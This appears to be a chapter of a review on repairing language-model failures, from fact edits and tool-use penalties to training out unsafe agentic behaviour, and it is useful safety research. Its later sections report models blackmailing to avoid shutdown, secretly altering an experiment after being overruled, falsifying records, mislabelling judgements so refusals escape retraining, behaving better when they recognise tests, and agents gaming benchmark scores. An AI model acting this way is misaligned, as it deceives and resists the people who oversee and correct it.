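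Some of the failures may also come from errors in the questions. Human reviewers judged that 93.6% of the generated questions had a correct reference answer. A model that answers one of the others correctly is marked wrong, so bad questions are concentrated among the failures. GPT-5.2 itself failed 29% of the generated questions when Huang and colleagues tested it. If the reviewers' figure holds for those questions, bad questions could account for about a fifth of its failures (6.4 of 29 percentage points), and training on the bad questions would teach it wrong answers. For a weak model that fails 80% of the questions, the share would be at most 8%. The owner of a strong model should therefore check its failures by hand before training on them.

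### Corrections written in words

If a person can describe the failure, the owner can try giving the description to the model. Murty, Manning and colleagues (2022), in *Fixing Model Bugs with Natural Language Patches*, wrote corrections such as "If a review gives 2 stars, the sentiment is negative". One part of their model estimates the probability g that the condition applies to an input. Another part predicts the label from the input and the correction together. The final prediction is

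g × (prediction with the correction) + (1 − g) × (original prediction).

When g is close to zero, the model keeps its old answer. The owner states in words a condition for which inputs the repair should apply to, and the test is whether g is high on inputs that meet the condition and low on the rest.

The model first had to learn to use such corrections from a small amount of synthetic data. One to seven corrections then raised accuracy by about 1 to 4 points on different parts of a sentiment dataset. Murty and colleagues found that fine-tuning might need as many as 100 labelled examples to match these gains.

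A corrective system prompt, an instruction placed before every input, needs no training but has no such gate. *Beacon* (Pandey, Puniya and colleagues, 2026; first released in October 2025) tested such prompts against sycophancy, the tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of sound reasoning. Each model had to choose between two replies to the same user message, one well reasoned and one sycophantic. Pandey and colleagues sorted the wrong choices on 75 messages by type, then wrote an instruction for each model aimed mainly at its most common errors.

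Llama 3.1 8B mostly erred by preferring replies that comforted the user, so its instruction told it to penalise emotional validation. Its accuracy fell from 88.0% to 78.7%. Gemma 2 27B mostly chose evasive replies, so its instruction told it to penalise hedging. Its accuracy fell from 93.3% to 61.3%. The published percentages imply these numbers of errors:

| Kind of error | Llama before | Llama after | Gemma before | Gemma after |
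|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prefers comforting replies | 5 | 11 | 1 | 6 |
| Prefers hedged replies | 0 | 0 | 3 | 8 |
| Prefers polite over direct replies | 3 | 5 | 1 | 15 |
| No kind given | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| All errors | 9 | 16 | 5 | 29 |

The kind of error that the instruction was meant to prevent became more common in both models. Pandey and colleagues say that the preference for polite replies "newly emerged" in Llama, but three of Llama's baseline errors already showed it. Gemma is a better example of one error replacing another, since most of its new errors were of a kind it had made only once before. Of the nine models that mostly followed the required answer format, six did worse with their instruction, two did the same, and one got one more item right.

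There are three reasons to discount these results. Each model classified its own errors. The baseline may already have contained a corrective instruction, because the standard judging prompt printed in the paper warns against polite and comforting replies. The added instructions were also extreme: Gemma was told that a confident stance is always better than an overly cautious one, which is bad advice for many personal questions. The study is therefore better evidence against blunt instructions than against corrective prompts in general. It does show that an owner has to test an instruction on all kinds of error, including the kind it is meant to correct.

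### Rewarding the decision to use a tool

Language models increasingly use tools such as web search and a Python interpreter, and developers often train them by rewarding only the final answer. A model can then search the web needlessly, ignore the results, answer correctly and still receive full reward. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Tool Use*, showed how this lets a shortcut form. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open-weight model, on 500 factual questions that benefit from search and 500 mathematics questions that benefit from Python. In each run, they added an irrelevant cue to all the factual questions. They measured how much more often the model searched on mathematics questions with the cue than on the same questions without it.

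Their remedy scores each decision to use a tool. A small judge model, GPT-5 Nano, uses the question and the tool call to decide whether a competent model could have answered without the tool. A correct final answer earns 1, and each unnecessary call subtracts 0.5. The table gives the increase in search calls caused by the cue, in percentage points, on DeepMath (harder problems) and GSM8K (school word problems).

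| Cue | DeepMath, answer reward only | DeepMath, with penalty | GSM8K, answer reward only | GSM8K, with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction to put the answer between tags | +21.7 | 0.0 | +9.5 | +0.3 |
| Made-up web index label | +19.9 | 0.0 | +39.2 | 0.0 |
| The word "reference" in brackets | +7.7 | +0.2 | +20.1 | +0.1 |

With the penalty, the cues had almost no effect, and accuracy on GSM8K questions containing them rose, for example from 83.0% to 92.8% for the web index label.

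These results cover three cues, all associated with search, and the researchers tested each model only on the cue from its own training. They did not report results for the penalty with the three code-related cues tried elsewhere in the study, such as a notebook cell header. Those cues had caused few unnecessary calls even without the penalty. Yang and colleagues think this is because the model never got much better at the mathematics questions, and a model associates a cue only with a tool it has learned to use well. The penalty was part of training from the start and prevented the shortcut from forming. Nobody has shown that it would remove the shortcut from a model that already had it. Each result comes from a single training run.

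The most important missing test is on factual questions. A model that had stopped searching would get a perfect score in the table above, and the penalty might push a model in that direction. Suppose searching raises accuracy on some factual questions from 25% to 55%, roughly the gain that training brought on the factual questions in this study. If the judge labels the search unnecessary, searching once earns 0.55 − 0.50 = 0.05 on average, while answering without it earns 0.25. The model would learn to stop searching on questions where search more than doubles its accuracy. How often this happens depends on the judge, which may label a search unnecessary because a stronger model would know the answer.

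Changing the training data might be a simpler remedy. For the answer-tag cue, the extra searching disappeared when 70% of the training questions with the cue were factual, but at 80% the increase was still 11.7 points on DeepMath. An owner who knows the cue could prevent the extra searching by adding the cue to enough mathematics questions, without running a judge.

### Reach, regressions and cost

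| Repair | Evidence of reach | Regressions | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Editing a fact in the weights | Paraphrases; rarely implied facts or multi-step questions | Small for one edit; severe after 1,000 edits in sequence | Little computing per fact; access to the weights |
| Training on found failures | Further failures from the same search; independence not shown for *PROBELLM* | Ordinary benchmark scores stable | Testers' time, or under $0.10 per generated question; a training run |
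| Gated corrections in words | Inputs that meet the stated condition | Limited by how well the gate works | One sentence each, after some initial training |
| Corrective system prompts | More errors of the targeted kind in both models examined here | Six of nine models did worse | One paragraph |
| Penalty for unnecessary tool calls | Three search cues, on mathematics questions | None on mathematics; factual questions not tested | A judge call for every tool call in training |

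A system prompt is the easiest of these fixes to try and to withdraw, so it is a reasonable first attempt if the owner runs a full set of tests before keeping it. Weight edits are nearly as easy, but they accumulate, and an owner who expects hundreds of corrections should not rely on them. Training on failures seems the best choice for a broad class of errors, if the owner holds some failure modes out of training. If the model gives right answers for wrong reasons, as with the unnecessary searches, the final answers will not reveal the failure, so the owner has to test or reward the intermediate steps.

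## Training out unsafe behaviour found in language models

Some failures of language models are dangerous, such as threatening someone, sabotaging work the model disagrees with, or helping with a harmful request. Testers mostly find such behaviour by staging situations that invite it. The developer then has to train it out in a way that also works outside those situations. The most detailed evidence on how well this works comes from Anthropic, which tested its own repairs to its Claude models.

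### The blackmail scenarios

In 2025, Anthropic reported that models from several companies sometimes did serious harm in fictional dilemmas to prevent a shutdown or protect a goal. It calls this agentic misalignment. In the best-known scenario, a model working through a company's emails learns that an employee is about to decommission it and that he is having an affair. Claude 4 models sometimes threatened to reveal the affair.

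*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes Anthropic's attempts to train out unsafe behaviour in its Claude models. The main measure was how often a model took the harmful option, averaged across three staged tests: blackmail, sabotaging research, and framing someone for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4's average was 22%.

The researchers considered three causes. Safety training might have accidentally rewarded the behaviour, training for other skills might have encouraged it, or safety training might not have covered such situations. They favour the last, because almost all of Claude 4's safety training consisted of chats in which the model had no tools. They argue that in unfamiliar situations the model falls back on what it learned from its original training text, which includes many stories about AIs that behave badly. Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when a scenario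 gave the AI a name other than Claude, which fits this account.

The rest of their evidence is less specific. Better safety data reduced the behaviour, and further safety training did not bring it back. Both results could also occur if other training had caused the problem and the new data outweighed it. Training the same model with and without the suspected data would be a more direct test.

### Training on scenarios like the test

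To repair the failure directly, Kutasov and colleagues generated scenarios similar to the tests, kept about 10,000 transcripts in which the assistant declined the harmful option, and trained the model on them. This lowered the rate of harmful behaviour only from 22% to 15%.

Next they added an instruction to the system prompt while generating the responses, for example to weigh the rules carefully and be open about uncertainty. Unlike a corrective prompt, the instruction served only to produce better training data, and they deleted it before training. The assistant still declined the harmful option but now also explained why. Training on these responses reduced the rate to about 3%, and roughly tripling the data reduced it to about 1%.

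Kutasov and colleagues conclude that the reasons in the training data matter more than the actions, but the filter may explain part of the gain. It discards every scenario in which the assistant took the harmful option, and the model most needs practice on those scenarios. With the added instruction, the assistant presumably resisted in more of the hard scenarios, so more of them stayed in the data. The team got similar results when they cut the datasets to 8,000 transcripts each, but that controls for the amount of data, not its difficulty.

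This training did not reduce misbehaviour in automated audits, which use situations unlike the training scenarios. Anthropic also used similar scenarios to train two released models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5. Sonnet 4.5's blackmail rate fell almost to zero, but in situations far from its training data it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which was not trained on such scenarios.

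That makes the repair a narrow patch, and the staged tests no longer count as held-out evidence about the underlying problem. Kutasov and colleagues think direct training is sensible for a narrow fault, such as weakness to one jailbreak (a prompt that gets a model to comply with requests it should refuse), but they regard blackmail as a sign of a much broader problem.

### Training on advice instead

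The better repair used conversations in which the user, not the AI, faces the dilemma. In one, the security architect of a power grid asks how far automated defences should be able to act without human approval. The assistant has no tools and only gives advice.

Claude wrote the data, starting from a summary of the worrying behaviour and from Anthropic's constitution, a document that describes how Claude should think and act. It generated dilemmas, revised the users' messages, and drafted a response to each, then rewrote each response using the relevant section of the constitution.

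| Training data for Claude Sonnet 4 | Approximate size | Harmful actions in the staged tests |
|---|---|---|
| None added | – | 22% |
| Similar scenarios, harmful option declined | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| Similar scenarios, with reasons | 29 million tokens | 3% |
| Similar scenarios, with reasons, more data | 85 million tokens | 1% |
| Advice | 3 million tokens | 1% |
| Advice, users' messages not revised | Not stated | 2% |
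| Advice, responses not rewritten | Not stated | 19% |

The advice data matched the best result from similar scenarios with 1/28 as much text. The post's introduction gives its rate as zero, but the comparison with the 19% implies about 1%. The advice data also gave the best overall score on an older version of Anthropic's automated audit, so its effect generalised more broadly than the larger dataset's.

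Training on responses that had not gone through the final rewriting step hardly worked, even though the system prompt used to generate them already encouraged answers in line with the constitution. The ablation does not show why rewriting helped. It may have supplied better reasons, as Kutasov and colleagues believe, but it may also have changed the advice itself or made the responses longer and more consistent. Rewriting the explanations while keeping the recommendations fixed would help separate these possibilities.

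The advice data is not entirely independent of the failure, because the researchers told Claude what behaviour worried them. But it came from a description of the failure rather than copies of the examples that exposed it. This is a good way to build repair data when the description is reliable, because the original scenarios can still be used as a test.

Training on documents also helped. Kutasov and colleagues trained models on invented articles about the constitution and fictional stories about AIs that behave well. A large set of these reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, even though the stories were not about blackmail. The baseline is higher here because this experiment measured blackmail alone, on a model with little other safety training. However, the models did not fully absorb the training. They answered differently when asked what Claude believes than when asked what they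 themselves believe, and the gap persisted even in Opus 4.5.

The improvements also survived later reinforcement learning, but Kutasov and colleagues tested this in environments meant to make the model harmless, the ones most likely to preserve the gain. Long training on coding or other agent tasks would be a harder test. Kutasov and colleagues also do not claim that their methods would stop a model from learning to exploit faulty rewards.

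### The same repair on open models

In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) tested the idea on models from other developers. Between the original training and the usual fine-tuning, they trained each model on documents about its specification, the text that sets out how it should behave.

In a small experiment, researchers trained two copies of a Llama model on different specification documents. One explained a set of cheese preferences by a liking for affordable things, and the other by a liking for American things. Both copies then trained on the same conversations about cheese. Afterwards, the first preferred cheaper art and transport, while the second took more pro-American political positions. The conversations fit either explanation, so the documents determined which one the model learned.

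They then wrote a specification about self-preservation and tested the models on agentic misalignment. The fine-tuning data was single-turn conversations, quite unlike the agentic tests.

| Model | Before repair | Fine-tuning with written reasoning | Documents, then fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 68% | 48% | 5% |
| Qwen3-32B | 54% | 14% | 7% |

Written reasoning alone did about as well on Qwen3-32B with far more fine-tuning data. The documents may therefore reduce the amount of data needed rather than improve the result. This study extends the finding of *Teaching Claude Why* to other models, but it is not an independent replication because three people worked on both.

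The content of the specification also mattered. Some models trained on bare rules reinterpreted their safety policies to justify a harmful action. Qwen2.5-32B did this 20% of the time with rules alone, 12% with more detailed rules, and 2% when the specification explained the values behind the rules.

### Failures in newer models

Anthropic has used these methods on every released model since Opus 4.5, which scored 0% on the original tests. In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) looked for other failures in newer models from several developers. They used Petri, an open-source tool in which one model simulates the users and environment of the model being tested.

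In one scenario, a research agent objects to an experiment on another model, but its managers overrule it. Some models then changed the experiment without permission, either openly or in secret. In a second scenario, a founder asks an agent to tidy company files in ways that hide a suspicious payment. Lynch and colleagues ran each scenario 20 times per model.

In a third experiment, models judged whether another model had followed its instructions. The other model had refused on ethical grounds, so the right label was always "non-compliant". The judges were told that this label would be used to train such refusals away. The last column gives the share of 90 judgements with the wrong label.

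| Model | Changed the experiment openly | Changed it in secret | Falsified company records | Wrong label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 13 of 20 | 0 | 8 of 20 | 62.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 11 of 20 | 0 | 0 | 82.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 2 of 20 | 0 | 3 of 20 | 83.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5 of 20 | 0 | 1 of 20 | 74.4% |
| GPT-5.5 | 7 of 20 | 0 | 13 of 20 | 11.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 8 of 20 | 11 of 20 | 6 of 20 | 1.1% |
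| DeepSeek V4 | 8 of 20 | 0 | 20 of 20 | 12.2% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 10 of 20 | 1 of 20 | 17 of 20 | 14.4% |

What the judges were told about the use of their labels caused much of the mislabelling. When Lynch and colleagues told them that "compliant" labels would be the ones used to discourage behaviour, Opus 4.8's error rate on the same transcripts fell from 74.4% to 3.3%. A stricter definition of compliance also helped, but the Claude models still mislabelled up to 23.3% of cases.

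These figures are not a ranking of the models. Lynch and colleagues refined their scenarios against particular models, so a low rate for another model may mean only that they did not find a version that would make it fail. The labelling transcripts all came from refusals by Claude Sonnet 4.6, on subjects that Claude models tend to treat as morally important.

Whether Anthropic's repair failed depends on how one describes the failure. On the available tests, the repair looks successful at stopping models from harming people to prevent their own shutdown, but the repaired models still work against their operator when they disagree. Teaching models to reason about values may even give them more to defend against an operator. Nobody has tested this, but one could by running the labelling experiment on Claude Sonnet 4 before and after the advice training.

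The labelling result also affects how developers measure repairs, because language models do much of the judging. When Lynch and colleagues had Opus 4.6 conduct an audit and label the result, it gave the wrong label in all ten runs in which it had learned that the right one would train away a refusal. Developers should check a sample of these judgements by hand and should not tell the judge how its labels will be used.

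### Safety training that holds only in some contexts

Claude 4's chat-based safety training did not carry over to agent tasks, and other repairs have the same weakness. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) took a version of GPT-4o that had become broadly misaligned after training on insecure code and tried to repair it with 10,000 examples of helpful and harmless chat. Misaligned answers to the eight standard questions almost disappeared, but when a system prompt about coding preceded the questions, the model still occasionally gave misaligned answers to two of them. Training on a second set of ordinary data gave the same result.

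Anthropic had reported a similar pattern in November 2025, finding that misbehaviour remained in agent tasks after chat-style safety training. *ClawSafety* (2026) cites Plaut's more reassuring finding that the effects of safety training in agents persist through later helpfulness training. However, the balance between safety and helpfulness differed between chat and agent settings.

The amount of misbehaviour a test finds can also depend on the form of the input. In *Narrow Fine-Tuning Erodes Safety Alignment in Vision-Language Agents* (2026), harmful training data made a small model that accepts images misbehave much more on tests with images (about 71%) than on text alone (about 41%). Training on harmless data and adjusting the model's internal activations each reduced the misbehaviour substantially, but neither removed it. A developer who tested only text would have underestimated both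 the original damage and what remained after the repair.

Behaviour that is good in one context can also spread to contexts where it is wrong. *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion* (2026) trained models on examples that were all appropriate in their own context, then tested them in related contexts where the same behaviour was inappropriate. In the gender equality tests, the rate of misaligned answers rose from 0.6–3.4% to 29.2–51.1%. The rise was smaller in the privacy tests. Checking each training example separately would not have revealed the problem, so the model's owner has to test related contexts as well.

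*Filtering Harmful Actions Isn't Enough* (2026) generated training data by prompting an agent to behave adversarially, then removed the harmful actions. Models trained on the remaining data still became misaligned. The tendency may survive in the wording or the order of the tool calls, but the study did not establish which. A transcript may therefore be bad training data even if the assistant did nothing harmful in it.

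One easy precaution is to vary the context during safety training. Kutasov and colleagues added tool descriptions and more varied system prompts to ordinary chat exercises containing harmful requests. Although the tools were never useful and the users' requests stayed the same, the model improved slightly faster on the staged agent tests than it did with the plain chats.

### When the model recognises the test

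All these tests assume that the model behaves as it would in real use. If it can distinguish staged situations from real ones, a narrow fix may appear general.

Suppose, with invented figures, that a model takes the harmful option in 20% of the situations it treats as real and in none that it recognises as tests. If it recognises 95% of staged situations, its measured rate is 1%, while its rate in real use is still 20%. Training against staged scenarios can produce such a model, because every training example is staged and "behave well in tests" therefore fits the data as well as "behave well" does.

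Testing the model on examples less like the ones that exposed the failure does not reveal this shortcut, because new scenarios, hidden benchmarks and long audits are also staged.

Lynch and colleagues warn that a model may act differently when it recognises an evaluation. Among other work, they cite a September 2025 study by Apollo Research and OpenAI on training models not to scheme, or covertly pursue their own aims. They also report that, in other work at Anthropic, suppressing Sonnet 4.5's internal representations of being evaluated raised its blackmail rate in the original scenario from 0% to about 7%.

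Sonnet 4.5 is also the model that Anthropic trained directly on staged scenarios. Part of its perfect score therefore seems to have depended on recognising the test. Suppressing any important representation might disturb a model's behaviour, however, so the fair comparison is between the original and repaired models with the representation suppressed in both. If the original's rate of unsafe behaviour rises a little and the repaired model's stays far below it, most of the repair is real.

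Reading what the model writes is a weaker check. In 12 of its 20 runs, Gemini 3.1 Pro said that the sabotage scenario might be a test. It secretly sabotaged the experiment in seven of those 12 runs and in four of the other eight, so voicing suspicion made little difference. But a model can recognise a test without saying so, and Gemini may have suspected one in some of the other eight runs too.

Published tests pose another difficulty because a newer model's training data may include descriptions of them. Kutasov and colleagues avoided this by using models originally trained before the blackmail scenario was published. Developers testing later models need unpublished scenarios.

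### Repairs designed by automated researchers

Finding a repair that generalises usually takes many attempts. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had teams of five Claude Opus 4.8 agents search for repairs to one failure at a time. The ten failures included deception, sycophancy, jailbreaks, privacy violations and following instructions hidden in data. The agents worked on small open models with about 2 to 7 billion parameters.

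Each agent read earlier work, proposed a training method, trained the model for about 30 minutes on one GPU and received a score. It could repeat this cycle for up to 48 hours. The agents could not train on benchmark questions or copy answers from a stronger model.

The score was the geometric mean of the gap closed on three to five benchmarks for the failure. If a method closes 60% of the gap on two benchmarks and nothing on the third, the ordinary average is 40% but the geometric mean is zero. A method therefore had to improve results on every benchmark to score above zero. The agents were not told about another benchmark, which tested whether the repair generalised.

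Anthropic reports that the best methods closed between 26% and 96% of the gap on the benchmarks being optimised, depending on the failure. For all ten failures, the highest-scoring method also beat the untrained model on the hidden benchmark. The gains carried over when the team applied the selected methods to models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large. In Petri audits of one, three and five turns, the repaired models did better for almost every combination of failure and audit length.

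The share of the gain that carried over to the Petri audits varies a good deal. Petri's judge rates the worst behaviour in a conversation from 1 (best) to 10 (worst). For following hidden instructions, the repair lowered the score from 8.7 to 2.1, closing 86% of the gap to the best possible score. For deception, it lowered the score from 7.5 to 5.7, closing only 28% of the gap, although the best method had closed 82% on the benchmarks. A method from the middle of the deception leaderboard did about as well in the audits as the top method, so much of the later progress on the benchmarks evidently did not make the model more honest elsewhere.

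The best method for reducing deception resembles repair with counterfactual pairs. It trained the model on pairs of prompts that differed only in whether a planted statement was true. The model had to correct the false statement and accept the true one. If it had seen only false statements, it might have learned to contradict whatever it read.

### Why several benchmarks were necessary

Chen and colleagues tested their design by giving one team a single benchmark for hidden instructions. The team's best method closed 70.9% of the gap on that benchmark. On two others that measure the same failure, it closed 2.0% of the gap on one and widened it by 11.9% on the other. Scores from several sources are harder to raise with a trick that works on only one.

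In a case study on sycophancy, the training method mattered more than the data. Plain fine-tuning closed at most 6.0% of the gap, even when the agents could construct any data the rules allowed. Adding a term that keeps the model close to a frozen copy of itself raised this to 18.7%, and lifting all restrictions on the method raised it to 26.4%. This seems to conflict with Anthropic's result that better-written data made plain fine-tuning work, but Claude wrote that data with the constitution in view. The agents could not use a stronger model, and a model with 2 billion parameters writes poor examples for itself.

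The agents' methods had to pass a check on general knowledge, mathematics and following instructions, but the check rejects only drops larger than about 11 to 13 points. Scores for following instructions fell for all ten failures, by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them. Each drop is within the margin of error, but chance is unlikely to explain a drop in all ten, so Chen and colleagues' phrase "largely preserving capability" is generous.

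Monitors that read the agents' reasoning and actions found attempts to cheat in 39 of 1,601 methods (2.4%), which Chen and colleagues excluded. In most cases, the agent resubmitted the same method in the hope of a lucky score. Others imitated a benchmark's format in the training data or misdescribed a forbidden plan. Only one of the excluded methods ranked in the top three for the failure it targeted. Agents that hid their intentions better would be harder to catch, so the hidden benchmark matters more than the monitors.

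In a larger trial, the agents tried to repair ten failures at once in two models, with 32 and 72 billion parameters, spending a week on each. On the smaller model, the best accepted method scored 21.6 out of 100. Another scored 48.0 but was rejected because it made the model refuse harmless requests too often. Most rejected methods failed for this reason in both models. Repairing one failure rarely made another worse, but making the models safer overall made them less helpful.

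Finally, Claude Sonnet 5 tried to repair an early version of the stronger Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours, its best method closed 65% of the gap using about 2,400 examples, while the released model closed 72%. The search optimised scores on the same kind of Petri audit that measured the result, so this is weaker evidence of a general repair than the hidden benchmarks. Chen and colleagues also did not test whether the gains persist after long training on other tasks.

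### Rapid repair of jailbreaks

Direct training on a known fault makes most sense for jailbreaks, because new ones keep appearing and each needs a quick response. *Rapid Response* (2024), by Peng and colleagues, tested how well a developer could respond after seeing only a few examples of each kind of jailbreak. The repair changes a second model that screens incoming requests and leaves the main model unchanged. A language model first generates more examples like the ones observed. The developer then uses these to update the screening model, for instance by fine-tuning it or adding examples to its prompt.

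Several of the five methods tested made the attacks much less effective, and more observed examples usually helped. When the researchers fine-tuned the screen, they adjusted its threshold so that it refused as often as before. Otherwise, a stricter screen could look better just by blocking more of everything.

Those tests used models from 2024 and earlier. The newer experiment by Chen and colleagues repaired the model itself and shows how far a jailbreak repair can fall short on benchmarks it was not built for. Three groups of eight agents worked on Phi-4-mini, a small open model, and each group optimised it for one benchmark.

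| Benchmark optimised | Gap closed on it (median agent's best method) | Average change on three unseen benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | 69.3% | Within 0.03 of zero |
| JailbreakBench | 24.2% | Within 0.03 of zero |
| StrongREJECT | 79.2% | Within 0.03 of zero |

The last column shows the change in score, on a scale from 0 to 1, for each group's winning method. In each group, the score improved on one unseen benchmark and got worse on the other two, so large gains on the known attacks did not improve resistance in general.

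Refusing more was again the easiest way to score well. On HarmBench, methods that failed the check on harmless requests closed 80.1% of the gap, compared with 28.6% for methods that passed. One method that failed left the model complying with 6% of harmless requests, when the check required 58%. A model owner repairing a jailbreak should therefore report three figures together: resistance to the known attack, resistance to kinds of attack left out of the repair, and the share of harmless requests the model still answers.
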